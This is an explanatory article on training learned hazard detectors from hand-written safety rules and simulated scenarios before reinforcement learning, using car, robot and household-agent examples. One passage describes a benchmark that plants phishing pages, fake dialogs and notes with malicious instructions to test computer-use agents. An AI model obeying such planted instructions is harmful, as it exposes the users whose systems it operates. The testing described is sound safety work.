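# Training hazard detectors from rule-based safety checks before reinforcement learning

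## What the method does and why anyone learns a rule they already have

A hazard detector is a trained classifier that scores how likely a situation or an action is to be hazardous. To build one from a rule, a programmer writes code that marks situations as hazardous or safe, a simulator produces many situations for the code to label, and a neural network learns to reproduce the labels. The network then penalises or blocks dangerous actions while another program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. Researchers have tried parts of this method on robots, simulated cars, game-playing agents and agents built on language models.

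A hazard here is a state or action that leads to a defined harm within a stated time unless something intervenes. The programmer has to choose both the harm and the time, called the horizon, which is how far ahead a check or detector looks.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent receives a description of its situation (the state), picks an action, and gets back a number (the reward) and a new state. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times, and training adjusts how it chooses an action in each state (the policy) to increase the total reward. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error* that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its surroundings avoids a catastrophic action only after it has taken that action, or a similar one, and suffered the result. For example, a driving agent would have to crash before it learned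 to avoid crashing.

Crashes in a simulator do no real damage, so the method moves the dangerous part of the learning there. Training the whole agent in simulation would make the detector unnecessary, but then everything the agent learned would have to carry over to the real task. With a detector, only the ability to recognize danger has to carry over, which is a smaller but still real requirement.

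### The sequence of steps

1. A programmer writes the rule-based check, or rule for short: hand-written code that marks a state or action as hazardous or safe.
2. A simulator generates scenarios, and the rule labels them. A scenario is one simulated situation with its starting conditions and the events that follow.
3. A neural network trains on the labelled scenarios, using only the inputs it will have in service. This network is the detector.
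4. The developers calibrate the detector on cases they kept out of training. They adjust its scores and pick a threshold, the score above which a case counts as hazardous. A calibrated score of 0.8 is right about 80% of the time, measured against a stated set of labels.
5. The developers collect the disagreements, meaning the cases that the rule and the detector mark differently, and adjudicate them: they decide by review or further simulation which verdict is right.
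6. Reinforcement learning starts, with the detector in place.

Few published studies carry out all six steps. *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) comes closest. It goes from a distance rule to a trained classifier to reinforcement learning, but leaves out calibration and a review of disagreements. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) covers the middle steps carefully. Its labels come from simulated contact between a ball and the walls or a block in a small maze, and its classifier uses camera frames and the ball's position and velocity. Its 3,000 episodes are split into separate sets for training (1,600), choosing settings (400), calibration (600) and testing (400).

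Some influential studies used labels from people instead of a rule. Saunders and colleagues trained a blocker to imitate a human overseer. The safety network in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator* (2016) learned from a human instructor and handed control of a simulated car to a safer policy in risky states. These studies are good evidence of how a learned detector affects an agent's training, but they can't show what happens when a detector and a written rule give different results.

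### A car closing on the car ahead

One example will serve throughout. A car travelling at 20 m/s follows another travelling at 12 m/s, and the gap between them is 20 m. The harm is a collision, and the only thing that counts as intervening is braking or steering by the following car. The rule computes time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed:

20 m ÷ (20 − 12) m/s = 2.5 s

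Suppose the rule marks a situation as hazardous when this figure is below 3 seconds. Then this one is hazardous.

The rule takes the positions and speeds from the simulator, where they are exact. Information of this kind, available in the simulator but not to the deployed system, is privileged state. The detector receives only frames from a camera on the front of the following car. No frame contains a distance or a speed, but the car ahead grows in the image as the gap closes, and Badki, Gallo and colleagues (2021), in *Binary TTC*, show how the growth gives the time. If α is the object's size in the first frame divided by its size in the second, and Δt is the time between the frames, then the time to contact is approximately

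Δt ÷ (1 − α)

With frames 0.1 seconds apart, the gap shrinks from 20 m to 19.2 m, so α is 0.96. The formula then gives 0.1 ÷ 0.04 = 2.5 seconds, the same as the rule.

The task is difficult because the signal is so small. If the car ahead is 90 pixels wide in the first frame, it is 93.75 pixels wide in the second. At exactly 3 seconds to collision, it would be 93.1 pixels wide. This clearly hazardous case differs from the rule's borderline by about two thirds of a pixel. Using frames further apart would widen the difference, but some disagreement near the limit is hard to avoid. Badki and colleagues made the task easier by having the network judge only whether contact comes before or after a set time. This takes 6.4 milliseconds per pair of frames.

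### Reasons to learn the rule

If the rule can run wherever the agent acts, fast enough and on inputs the agent has, there may be no reason to learn it. *Don't do it* (2022) offers a small test of this. It compared agents that explored a game environment called Crossroad under hand-written safety rules with an agent that explored it under a learned classifier, and their learning curves were almost identical. The paper presents this as encouraging, because learned rules could spare people the work of writing them. The result also suggests that a learned copy adds little for someone who has already written the rule.

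In the car example, the rule can't run in deployment because it needs privileged state. This is probably the most common reason to train a detector. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. The safety check counted a red block as fallen once it tilted to within 1 radian of the ground plane. That angle is available only in the simulator, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise a fall from the robot's own observations, chiefly two camera views. For a later task, in which a physical robot handled an open bag of sweets, the exact state was unavailable and they labelled the images by hand.

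Physical humanoid robots also cannot measure some of what the simulator supplies, namely their overall position and velocity and the forces on them. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fall detector for a full-size humanoid that uses the tilt and motion of the body and the positions and speeds of the joints. The team labelled the last 100 milliseconds before impact as falling and the first two thirds of each recorded fall as safe. They left the stretch in between out of training because nobody could say when the fall had become unavoidable.

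Speed alone can justify training a network on a rule that already exists. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, starts from a check that takes far more computation than a distance formula. For each new view of the surroundings, a numerical solver works out from which states the robot can still avoid every obstacle, given how sharply it can turn and brake. That takes about 1 second for a simple robot model and 2 seconds for a richer one, while the trained network takes about 2 milliseconds. Derajić built the network for a motion planner, but slow checks are a bigger problem in reinforcement learning. Over ten million steps, a one-second check at every step would take 116 days, and a two-millisecond one would take under six hours. The network does make errors. For the simpler robot model, 1.6% of all states in the validation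 data were unsafe according to the solver but safe according to the network. Derajić also warns that a network can't have a stronger guarantee than the target it learned from.

Many rules check only the current state or the next step, but harm often takes longer to develop. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) point out that four-legged robots usually fail over several steps as they drift into unfamiliar states. In one run of the block-lifting task, the classifier for fallen blocks raised the alarm at step 28, when the blocks were already down. A second monitor, which Nakamura and colleagues trained to recognise states from which failure was unavoidable, raised it at step 14, as the blocks began to tip.

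A network that copies a one-step rule still predicts hazards only one step ahead. To predict further ahead, it needs labels based on later outcomes, which are easy to get in a simulator because the developers can let the scenario run on and see how it ends. In *Obstacle Avoidance Using a Monocular Camera* (2020), a frame counted as a collision example if the simulator reported a collision in any of the next ten frames. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) gets a similar effect by passing the failure signal back from each state to the one before it, with a discount that limits how far back it travels.

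Another reason to learn a rule is to cover cases its author did not foresee. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a study of language-model agents that use software tools, labelled 2,947 agent steps for safety. Fixed rules based on the tool's name and the file's sensitivity were enough to label 85% of the steps. A language model judged the other 15%, which involved tools or files that the rules did not cover. Coverage seems to me the weakest reason for learning from a rule alone.

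A detector trained only on cases the rule covers will still score an unfamiliar tool, but its training does nothing to make that score correct. Labels for cases the rule doesn't cover have to come from another source, as they did here.

Finally, a rule may give a yes or no where the developers want a graded score, for instance to make a penalty grow with the danger. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, took one recorded collision and shifted the car's path sideways in small steps, up to 6 m. A rule-based score fell from 1.0 to 0.0 between two paths 0.02 m apart. Their learned score changed by at most 0.019 between neighbouring paths, but it was also rather flat, with all its changes across all the paths adding up to 0.19. Some rules are already graded, however. Time to collision, for example, is a continuous number until someone applies a cutoff of 3 seconds.

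### Three verdicts and two kinds of error

The rule and the detector each mark a case as hazardous or safe. A case can also have a reference label, which is the best available judgment of whether it really was hazardous, based on the outcome or careful review.

In the car example, the simulation continues while the following car holds its speed and lane. If the car ahead does the same, they collide after 2.5 seconds and the reference label is hazardous. If the car ahead turns off the road after one second, they don't collide and the reference label is safe. The rule labels both cases hazardous because the starting positions and speeds are the same.

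Some published datasets combine outcomes and rules in a single label. *AgentDrive* (2026), a driving dataset, labels a simulated run "unsafe" if the car crashed, ran a red light, or its time to collision ever fell below a set limit. The crash is an outcome and the time limit is a rule. A detector could match this label very well but predict crashes poorly.

Luo and colleagues measured how well their rule-based training target and the network trained on it each ranked recorded collisions above non-collisions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rule-based target scored 0.648 and the network scored 0.793. A version of the network trained without an extra signal about emergency manoeuvres, leaving the rule-based target as its only source of labels, scored 0.821. So a network can rank collisions more accurately than the rule it was trained on. Training on the rule may not fully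 explain the gain, because the network also had a physical formula for safe following time built into it.

Errors are judged against a reference label. A miss is a hazardous case that the rule or detector marks safe, and a false alarm is a safe case that it marks hazardous. The percentages in the table come from a simpler experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, in which a simulated car has to steer around a circular obstacle. They compared an image-based detector with a precise numerical solution, which served as the reference.

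| | Reference label: hazardous | Reference label: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: hazardous | Correct alarm (21.7%) | False alarm, or false positive (2.1%) |
| Verdict: safe | Miss, or false negative (0.3%) | Correct all-clear (75.9%) |

The detector therefore missed about 1.4% of the hazardous states and gave false alarms on about 2.7% of the safe ones. A second detector, which was given the exact state, missed 5% of the hazardous states and gave false alarms on 1% of the safe ones. Their scores on F1, a common summary of accuracy, are nearly the same (0.984 and 0.987), although the second detector missed hazards more than three times as often.

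Summary figures mislead even more when hazards are rare. In the data for *Obstacle Avoidance Using a Monocular Camera*, only 1,890 of 295,183 frames came shortly before a collision. A detector that marked every frame safe would be right on 99.4% of frames but miss every crash.

The same table works for the rule, but not for comparing the detector with the rule, because neither is the reference label. That comparison shows only where the two disagree, and either could be wrong each time. It misses the cases where they agree and are both wrong. Suppose the cars are still 20 m apart but both are travelling at 20 m/s. The gap is not closing, so the rule marks the situation safe, and a detector that has learned the rule well does the same. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s² and the following car does not react, they collide in about 2.2 seconds. A developer who reviews only the disagreements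 will not see this case.

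## Writing the rule-based check and the errors it contains

Time to collision gives no warning while the gap between the cars is steady. Other rules catch that case but miss others. The cases a rule misses depend on what it measures and on what its author assumed would happen next.

### The main kinds of rule

Some rules simply list actions that the agent must not take in certain situations. *Don't do it* tried this in five games. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, one of its rules amounts to:

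close(agent, car) and north(agent, car) → do not move up

When the agent picks a forbidden action, the program substitutes a random action that breaks no rule. If every action breaks a rule, it picks any action. A rule like this needs the positions of the objects but no model of how they move.

The paper's learned classifier was a logistic regression, a very simple model, and its inputs were the same sort of exact relations between objects. The researchers tried it only in Crossroad, the simplest of the five games. Its success there is weak evidence that a network working from camera images would also succeed.

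Time to collision adds a prediction, namely that both cars will hold their speed. In the running example (20 m apart, at 20 and 12 m/s) it was 2.5 seconds, under the 3-second cutoff. Suppose the developers find that the rule raises too many false alarms and lower the cutoff to 2 seconds. The rule now marks the situation safe. But if the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and the following car does nothing, the gap closes by 8t metres because of the difference in speed and by another 3t² because of the braking:

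20 = 8t + 3t²

The solution is about 1.6 seconds. The collision comes inside the rule's own 2-second horizon, and the rule misses it.

At a junction, cars approach from different directions, so one gap and one closing speed are not enough to predict when they would collide. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) draw a circle around each vehicle and solve for the time at which the circles touch. For cars in the same lane, they use a safe distance because they consider time to collision too crude.

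That distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, designed it around the worst case. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The following car accelerates for its whole reaction time, and only then brakes, fairly gently. The gap has to be large enough for the following car to stop in time even so:

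d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the following car and the car ahead, ρ is the reaction time, a is the following car's maximum acceleration, b is its minimum braking, and B is the maximum braking of the car ahead. The first two terms are the distance covered while reacting. The third is the following car's braking distance, and the last is the distance the car ahead covers before it stops. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

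Abouelazm and colleagues used a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and values of 6, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B, in slow traffic at junctions. With those values, the running example gives:

6 + 0.27 + 59.4 − 9 = 56.7 m

The actual gap is 20 m, so the rule marks the situation as dangerous. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the safe distance is 40.7 m, so the rule also catches the case that time to collision misses.

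Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, says RSS aims for rules that guarantee, as a mathematical theorem, that cars which follow them avoid collisions. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used theorem-proving software to prove this for cars moving along a lane, provided the cars start at a safe distance and stay within the stated limits on acceleration and braking. They also derived monitors that check, during a simulation, whether the cars are still moving as the proof requires.

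Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car boxed in by traffic can do nothing to rule out a crash, so the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aim only to stop a car from causing one. A label from the RSS safe-distance formula therefore records whether a driver is keeping a defensible distance, not whether a collision is coming. For example, the formula labels two cars travelling at 20 m/s with 40 m between them as dangerous, although cars in that situation almost never collide.

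A control barrier function is a way to judge actions. The developers choose a function h of the state that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. An action passes if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It never falls below zero as long as the agent always has, and takes, an action that passes.

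For the two cars, h could be the gap minus the distance the following car needs to slow to the speed of the car ahead, braking at 4 m/s². That distance is 8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 8 m, so h is 12 m. With α at 0.5 per second, h may shrink by at most 6 m per second. Holding speed would shrink it by 8 m per second, so the following car has to brake at 1 m/s² or more. With α at 1 per second, the following car could accelerate at up to 2 m/s².

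All this assumes that the car ahead holds its speed. If it brakes at 6 m/s² and α is 0.5, the following car has to brake at 7 m/s², more than the 4 m/s² built into h. An earlier method that used these functions had a similar limit. According to *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024), it could not deal with moving obstacles outside its control, such as other traffic.

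For agents that operate a computer, a rule can be a list of forbidden events. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, built a system called SCOPE-Gen that writes ordinary computer tasks and plants hazards in them. The hazards are fake dialog boxes, deceptive text, phishing pages, stray login details and notes with malicious instructions. Each comes with its own check. The safety score for a run of T steps is a product:

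r = 1[(s₁, a₁) ∉ H] × … × 1[(s_T, a_T) ∉ H]

H is the set of forbidden combinations of state and action. The score is a product with one factor per step, which is 1 if the step is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden, so a single forbidden step makes the whole score 0. The check runs after every step because checking only the final state could miss a hazard if the agent triggered it and then put everything back.

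In the phishing tasks, the check reads the address of the open page. It counts clicking or typing in the body of the fake page as a hazard, but not using the address bar to leave. The check works only because the developers planted the fake page and know its address, which is privileged state.

What a check catches can depend on when it runs. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong et al., 2026) uses a benchmark of simulated household tasks that has 77 conditions for actions during a task and 244 for the state at the end. In one task, a robot has to clean a dusty electric fan with a wet paper towel. The robot proposed wiping the fan while it was running. A check before the action caught this, and the robot, given another chance, switched the fan off. It later declared the task finished with the sink still running, and a check at the end caught that error.

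The final check would not have caught the wet towel if the robot had switched the fan off afterwards. A running sink is not a problem until the robot leaves it. Lee and colleagues trained the robot's model on pairs of safe and unsafe actions so that it would prefer the safe action in each pair. They did not use the checks in reinforcement learning.

### How rules go wrong

| Error | Example with cars | Effect |
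|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | A 2-second rule gives its first alarm 40 m from a stopped car, but a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop | The alarm comes too late |
| Wrong motion assumption | The rule is based on steady speeds, and the car ahead brakes | Miss |
| Missing object type | The code checks the distance to every car, and the obstacle is a fallen tree | Miss |
| Badly placed cutoff | A reaction time of 1 second instead of 0.3 raises the RSS distance from 56.7 m to 98.5 m | Misses if the cutoff is too lax, false alarms if it is too strict |
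| Coding mistake | The programmer types ½a in place of ½aρ² | Either |

*Don't do it* attributes its remaining collisions mainly to its rules looking only one step ahead. In Freeway, the player can reach a spot where no move avoids the next car. Deaths fell in all five games, but by less in games such as Ms. Pac-Man, where the player must plan several steps ahead to avoid a trap. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by choosing only catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent. They note that in Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

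Developers can easily overlook a short horizon when they also use it to define a hazard. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m from the stopped car, is 2.25 seconds from impact. If a hazard is defined as a collision within 2 seconds, the rule's verdict and the reference label are both "safe", even though the car can no longer stop in time. Comparing the two would not reveal this error, because the mistake is in the definition.

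Motion assumptions are easier to fix. Krasowski and Althoff assumed steady course and speed for ordinary encounters between ships, but judged this inadequate for detecting an imminent collision. For emergencies, they calculated every position the other ship could reach in the next three minutes, given limits on its speed and acceleration. Applying the same approach to the two cars would allow for any braking up to 8 m/s² and put the earliest collision at 1.45 seconds. The 2-second rule would then trigger the alarm, but it would also do so in many cases where the car ahead never brakes.

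The household benchmark's safety conditions are missing an object type, since none of them covers sharp objects. Lee and colleagues added new objects, including carving knives, to test robots in unfamiliar scenes, but left the conditions unchanged. A robot could therefore mishandle a knife and still get a perfect safety score.

The check for fake dialog boxes may produce false alarms. Kang and colleagues write that an agent should ignore or close the dialog, but their check counts any click inside it as a hazard, including a click on the close button if that button is inside the dialog. For RSS, developers have to choose the reaction time and the acceleration and braking limits, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to help choose them.

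Testing can miss coding mistakes. Leaving out the factor ρ² adds 2.7 m to the safe distance when the reaction time is 0.3 seconds but changes nothing when it is 1 second, so a programmer who tests only with 1 second will not find the mistake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish software bugs and hardware faults from bad decision logic, and stress that a car without bugs or faults can still crash because its logic is bad. The other four errors in the table are errors of logic, so better programming will not remove them. All five errors produce wrong training labels, and nothing in the data distinguishes these from correct ones.

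### What a strict rule costs

Stricter rules prevent more harm but interfere more with the task. Krasowski and Althoff measured this with simulated ships that had to reach a goal area without breaking the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. They wrote those rules as logical formulas and let the agent choose only actions that satisfied them.

One group of agents trained with this check from the start. Two other groups, a plain baseline and one that received extra reward for following the rules, trained without it. The researchers tested each of these groups with and without the check. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the ship reached its goal.

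| Agent | Handcrafted scenarios | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no check | 86.8% | 83.1% |
| Baseline, check added after training | 44.0% | 78.3% |
| Rule reward, no check | 90.7% | 84.7% |
| Rule reward, check added after training | 47.6% | 82.4% |
| Trained with the check | 86.3% | 78.2% |

Without the check, the ships collided in about 3% of the handcrafted scenarios and 0.4% of the recorded ones. With it, they never collided.

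The paper reports that goal-reaching fell by about 40% in handcrafted scenarios and about 5% in recorded ones, where both figures are percentage points. The drop in handcrafted scenarios was about 43 points, or nearly half of the agents' successes. In recorded scenarios, it was 4.8 points for the baseline agents and 2.3 for the others.

Krasowski and Althoff think the large drop occurs because the check forces a ship into avoidance manoeuvres, which take it into situations that the agent rarely or never encountered in training. The recorded encounters were less dangerous, and emergency manoeuvres took up about 2% of their time steps, compared with about 10% in the handcrafted scenarios. The recorded set was also small, with 49 scenarios, so each one counts for about 2 percentage points.

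The agents that trained with the check did almost as well in the handcrafted scenarios as the baseline without it. Most of the loss therefore came from adding the check late, and little from the strictness of the rules. This supports putting the detector in place before reinforcement learning starts.

A rule can also reduce one hazard while increasing another. Abouelazm and colleagues added risk penalties, based partly on RSS, to the reward of a simulated driving agent. In the lightest traffic they tested, collisions fell from 35.5% of runs to 19.6%. But the share of runs that ended off the road rose from 0.2% to 7.3%, even though the reward also penalized leaving the road.

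### Testing a rule before using its labels

Developers can find some errors before the rule labels anything. SCOPE-Gen does this for its task evaluators, the programs that decide whether an agent has completed a task. One language model writes the evaluator. Another builds a successful result and several realistic failures, for example by leaving out a step. The system then runs the evaluator on the starting state s₀, the successful state s⁺ and each failed state s⁻, and accepts it only if

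e(s₀) = 0, e(s⁺) = 1, and e(s⁻) < 1 for every failure

If the evaluator doesn't pass, the language model rewrites it. After two unsuccessful repairs, the system discards the task.

In one spreadsheet task, the agent has to enter a formula and display the result to two decimal places. The evaluator gave 0 to the untouched sheet, 1 to the correct one, and 0.5 to two sheets that each met only one requirement. Another test changed two unrelated cells in the correct sheet to confirm that the score stayed at 1.

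Kang and colleagues describe this procedure for the task evaluators, not the hazard checks. It should also work for hazard checks if the test cases are whole runs, because an agent can trigger a hazard and undo it before the end. One useful test case would be a run in which the agent closes the fake dialog and does nothing unsafe. If the check marks that run unsafe, the developers have found a false alarm.

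For the car rule, the most useful tests are pairs of runs that start the same way and end differently. In the running example, the car ahead could turn off the road in one run and brake at 6 m/s² in the other. A rule that uses only the starting positions and speeds labels both runs the same, so no cutoff will get both right. The developers then have to add an input, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, or choose which of the two errors to accept.

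Tests like these cover only the failures that a person or a language model thought of. They would probably catch a bad cutoff, and they would catch the missing ρ² if they used more than one reaction time. They would not reveal the missing condition for knives unless whoever wrote them thought to include knives.

Mistakes in a hazard check matter more once the check is part of an agent's reward, but *Beyond Task Completion* does not test this. The researchers used hazard checks to select demonstrations. From 914 tasks with planted hazards, they kept 460 runs in which the agent recognised the risk and finished the task safely. The later reinforcement learning stage used only tasks without planted hazards. During that stage, success on a standard set of computer tasks rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, while the share of attacks avoided on a separate safety benchmark fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. The agent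 kept most of its safe behaviour, but the result doesn't show what an agent would do if the hazard checks were part of its reward.

The checks also contributed little to that safety score. The training data included 81 hand-picked examples of refusing a task, and without them only 13% of attacks were avoided.

### Whether hand-written rules can cover enough

Saunders and colleagues rejected hand-written checks from the start and had a person label actions instead. They argue in a footnote that a program to recognise dangerous actions does not scale to complex settings where accidents are diverse. The household benchmark gives some idea of the work involved, with 321 conditions for the 110 tasks that carry any risk, about three per task. These conditions still leave out sharp objects.

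The reply is that this method doesn't need a complete rule. The rule gives developers a starting set of many easily produced labels, and they can correct both the rule and the detector as they find mistakes. This is a good answer for accidents that the rule covers badly, because a wrong cutoff or a poor motion assumption will show up in simulated runs that end in a crash after the rule marked them safe.

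Accidents that nobody foresaw are harder to catch. A rule with no condition for knives never marks a scene unsafe because of a knife. A detector trained on its labels will probably do the same, so reviewing the cases where the two disagree won't reveal the error. A simulator that doesn't model cuts won't record the harm either. The information has to come from another source, such as a person who looks at the scene.

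Human labels do not fully solve the problem of diverse accidents either. Saunders and colleagues trained a blocker on human labels. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where catastrophes were simple, but not in Road Runner, where they were more varied.

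## Generating and labelling simulated scenarios

A rule can label a million scenarios with little computation, but very few of them will end in harm if the simulated traffic behaves normally. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck's planning software as another vehicle cut in front of the truck, adding random errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. Its true crash rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, but these runs give a detector no crashes to learn from.

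Cases that a rule marks hazardous are easier to find than collisions. *Real-Time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk* (Wulfe, Chintakindi and colleagues, 2018) used 45 minutes of recorded traffic on a US highway. Time to collision fell below 3 seconds in about 5% of the samples, but there were no collisions. Such data are enough to teach a detector the 3-second rule, but testing whether the rule is right requires scenarios that include collisions.

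### Causing failures on purpose

The simplest remedy is to disturb the system until it fails. For SafeFall, the humanoid fall detector, Meng and colleagues took six causes of falls from experiments on the physical robot and reproduced them in simulation while the robot walked.

| Cause | What the simulator did |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Added 2 to 10 times the noise used in training the walking controller |
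| External force | Changed the torso's velocity by up to 2 m/s forwards or backwards and 1 m/s sideways |
| Foot slip | Pushed the standing foot sideways, forwards or backwards at 1 m/s |
| Trip | Added unfamiliar terrain and obstacles up to 15 cm high |
| Delay | Held up the response to sensor readings by up to 200 milliseconds |
| Wrong body model | Scaled joint stiffness and damping by 0.2 to 3 and moved the centre of mass by 0.1 m |

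Each run had one to three causes, and combinations of causes appeared about as often as they did on the real robot. The 81,920 runs included falls and recoveries. The team used 65,536 for training and 16,384 for validation.

The simulator records when the robot hits the ground, and SafeFall's labels depend only on that moment and the hand-set limits described earlier (the first two thirds safe, the last 100 milliseconds falling). SafeFall has no rule about the robot's state, such as a maximum tilt, so it can't show what happens when a rule and a detector disagree.

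The time limit still affects the detector. The table gives the average warning time before impact and the share of stable states that the detector wrongly marked as falling.

| Final stretch labelled as falling | False alarms | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| 200 ms | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| 400 ms | 0.16% | 0.70 s |

The 0.41-second figure is attributed to the 100-millisecond limit in the paper's text but listed under the 200-millisecond limit in its results table. When the team labelled the whole final third of each run as falling, the warning time grew to 1.22 seconds and the false alarm rate rose to 4.1%.

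The detector runs 50 times a second, so a false-alarm rate of 0.06% would mean one false alarm every 33 seconds if the errors were evenly spread. However, the errors probably come in clusters, and the simulated disturbances are harsher than those in ordinary walking. Push tests on the physical robot produced no false alarms.

After training the detector, Meng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy that protects the robot as it falls. Training began with random poses just above the ground, then used states from the recorded runs that the detector had marked as unsafe. The reward penalised contact forces and strain on the joints, and weighted contact on the head and hands at least 1,000 times as heavily as contact elsewhere.

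The team tested the policy on more than 5,000 simulated falls. Compared with a robot that kept trying to walk, the policy reduced peak contact force by 68.3% and peak joint torque by 78.4%. Compared with damping, a harder baseline in which the joints only resist movement, the reductions were 59% and 57%, and contacts with protected parts such as the head and hands dropped from 56% to 0.7%. The test falls came from the same procedure as the training falls, which favours the policy. On the physical robot, the peak impulse was 22% lower than with damping.

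The protective policy also worked with a second walking controller that had a different gait, halving the peak contact force. The detector needed retraining for that controller because a new gait changes what the moments before a fall look like.

### Labelling a state by what happens next

Counting back from impact gives little information about when a fall became unavoidable. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, tested this more directly with humanoids performing flips. They restarted the simulation from each saved state and checked whether anything other than the feet touched the ground within the next second. They did this separately for a policy that continued the flip and one that aborted it and tried to land upright.

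The same state can therefore have two labels, depending on what the agent does next. A robot in mid-air may be about to fall if it continues the flip but not if it aborts. Similarly, in the car example, the state is hazardous if the following car holds its speed but may be safe if it brakes. Developers have to specify the agent's next actions before the simulator can label a state.

Ju and colleagues also retrained SafeFall-style detectors on their own simulated flips. They allowed each detector false alarms on at most 1% of the stable runs in the data used to set its threshold. Their own detector caught 91.7% of falls and gave an average warning of 0.42 seconds. The SafeFall-style detector with the 100-millisecond limit caught 85.8% and gave 0.21 seconds. Raising the limit to 500 milliseconds increased the warning to 0.32 seconds, but at 1,000 milliseconds both detection and warning got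 worse. The two methods also weight errors differently in training, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

Matching the starting states of the simulations to those the detector would encounter in use affected the decision to switch policies more than the network's design, the length of its memory and the choice of sensors combined.

### Sampling dangerous scenes more often

Deliberate disturbances produce plenty of hazards but lose track of how common each one is. Importance sampling keeps track. The developers draw scenes from an altered distribution q, in which dangerous scenes are more common, and give each scene a weight that undoes the change:

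P(collision) = average over scenes drawn from q of [p(s) ÷ q(s)] × Y(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of scene s in ordinary traffic, q(s) is its probability in the altered distribution, and Y(s) is 1 if the scene ends in a collision and 0 otherwise.

Suppose tailgating occurs in 1% of ordinary scenes, 10% of tailgating scenes end in a collision, and no other scenes do. The true collision rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary scenes would contain about one collision. If the developers make half the scenes tailgating, 1,000 scenes contain about 50 collisions. Each has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate is

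50 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1%

The answer is the same, but it now rests on 50 collisions instead of one.

The method becomes unreliable if q leaves out part of the danger. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can produce enormous weights. Suppose cut-ins are also 1% of ordinary traffic and also end in a collision 10% of the time, but q makes them only 0.01% of scenes. The true collision rate is now 0.2%. In 99 out of 100 batches of 1,000 scenes, there will be no cut-in collision, so most developers would see a stable estimate near 0.1%, half the true value. In the remaining batch, a single collision with a weight of 100 will add 10 percentage points to the estimate.

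Wulfe and colleagues used importance sampling to train a detector of collisions 10 to 20 seconds ahead. They built a statistical model of the cars and drivers in a highway lane, then searched for starting conditions that caused more collisions in that period. The search selected an attentive driver in a car moving slower than the one ahead, because an inattentive driver tends to crash within the first 10 seconds, too early to count. The slower car speeds up to catch the one ahead, and if its driver then becomes distracted, it keeps accelerating until the two collide.

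The researchers labelled a scene by simulating it many times and recording the share of runs that ended in a collision. This Monte Carlo estimate gives a graded label instead of a yes or no, but it is imprecise. For a scene with a true risk of 2%, 100 runs give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The researchers also used the weights in training, so an oversampled scene counted for less. Without the weights, oversampling distracted drivers would make a detector whose inputs don't reveal distraction score ordinary scenes too high, and the developers would have to correct this in calibration.

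To make up for differences between simulated and real traffic, the researchers tried domain adaptation. They trained a second network to classify samples as real or simulated from the detector's internal features, and trained the detector to produce features that make this difficult.

The team tested the full method only between two simulated datasets, one of which stood in for real data. Adding simulated crashes improved predictions for risky scenes, and adaptation helped most when the stand-in data contained few collisions. The real traffic data contained no collisions, so the team used a time to collision below 3 seconds as the prediction target. They didn't use importance sampling in this test. Simulated data helped when real examples were scarce, but with more real examples, a detector trained on real data alone did best. The study therefore supports using simulation to supplement scarce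 real data, but its real-world result concerns predicting when a safety rule is triggered rather than actual crashes.

### Searching for failures and for the rule's boundary

Newer methods search for failures directly. Warner and colleagues tried two on the truck that had not crashed in 2,000 ordinary runs. Adaptive stress testing trains an agent to choose the sensor errors, rewarding it for errors that are plausible and cause a crash. This method caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling generates many sets of errors, keeps those that bring the truck closest to the other vehicle, trains a generative model on them, and repeats the process. This method caused a crash in 3.1% of 300 runs.

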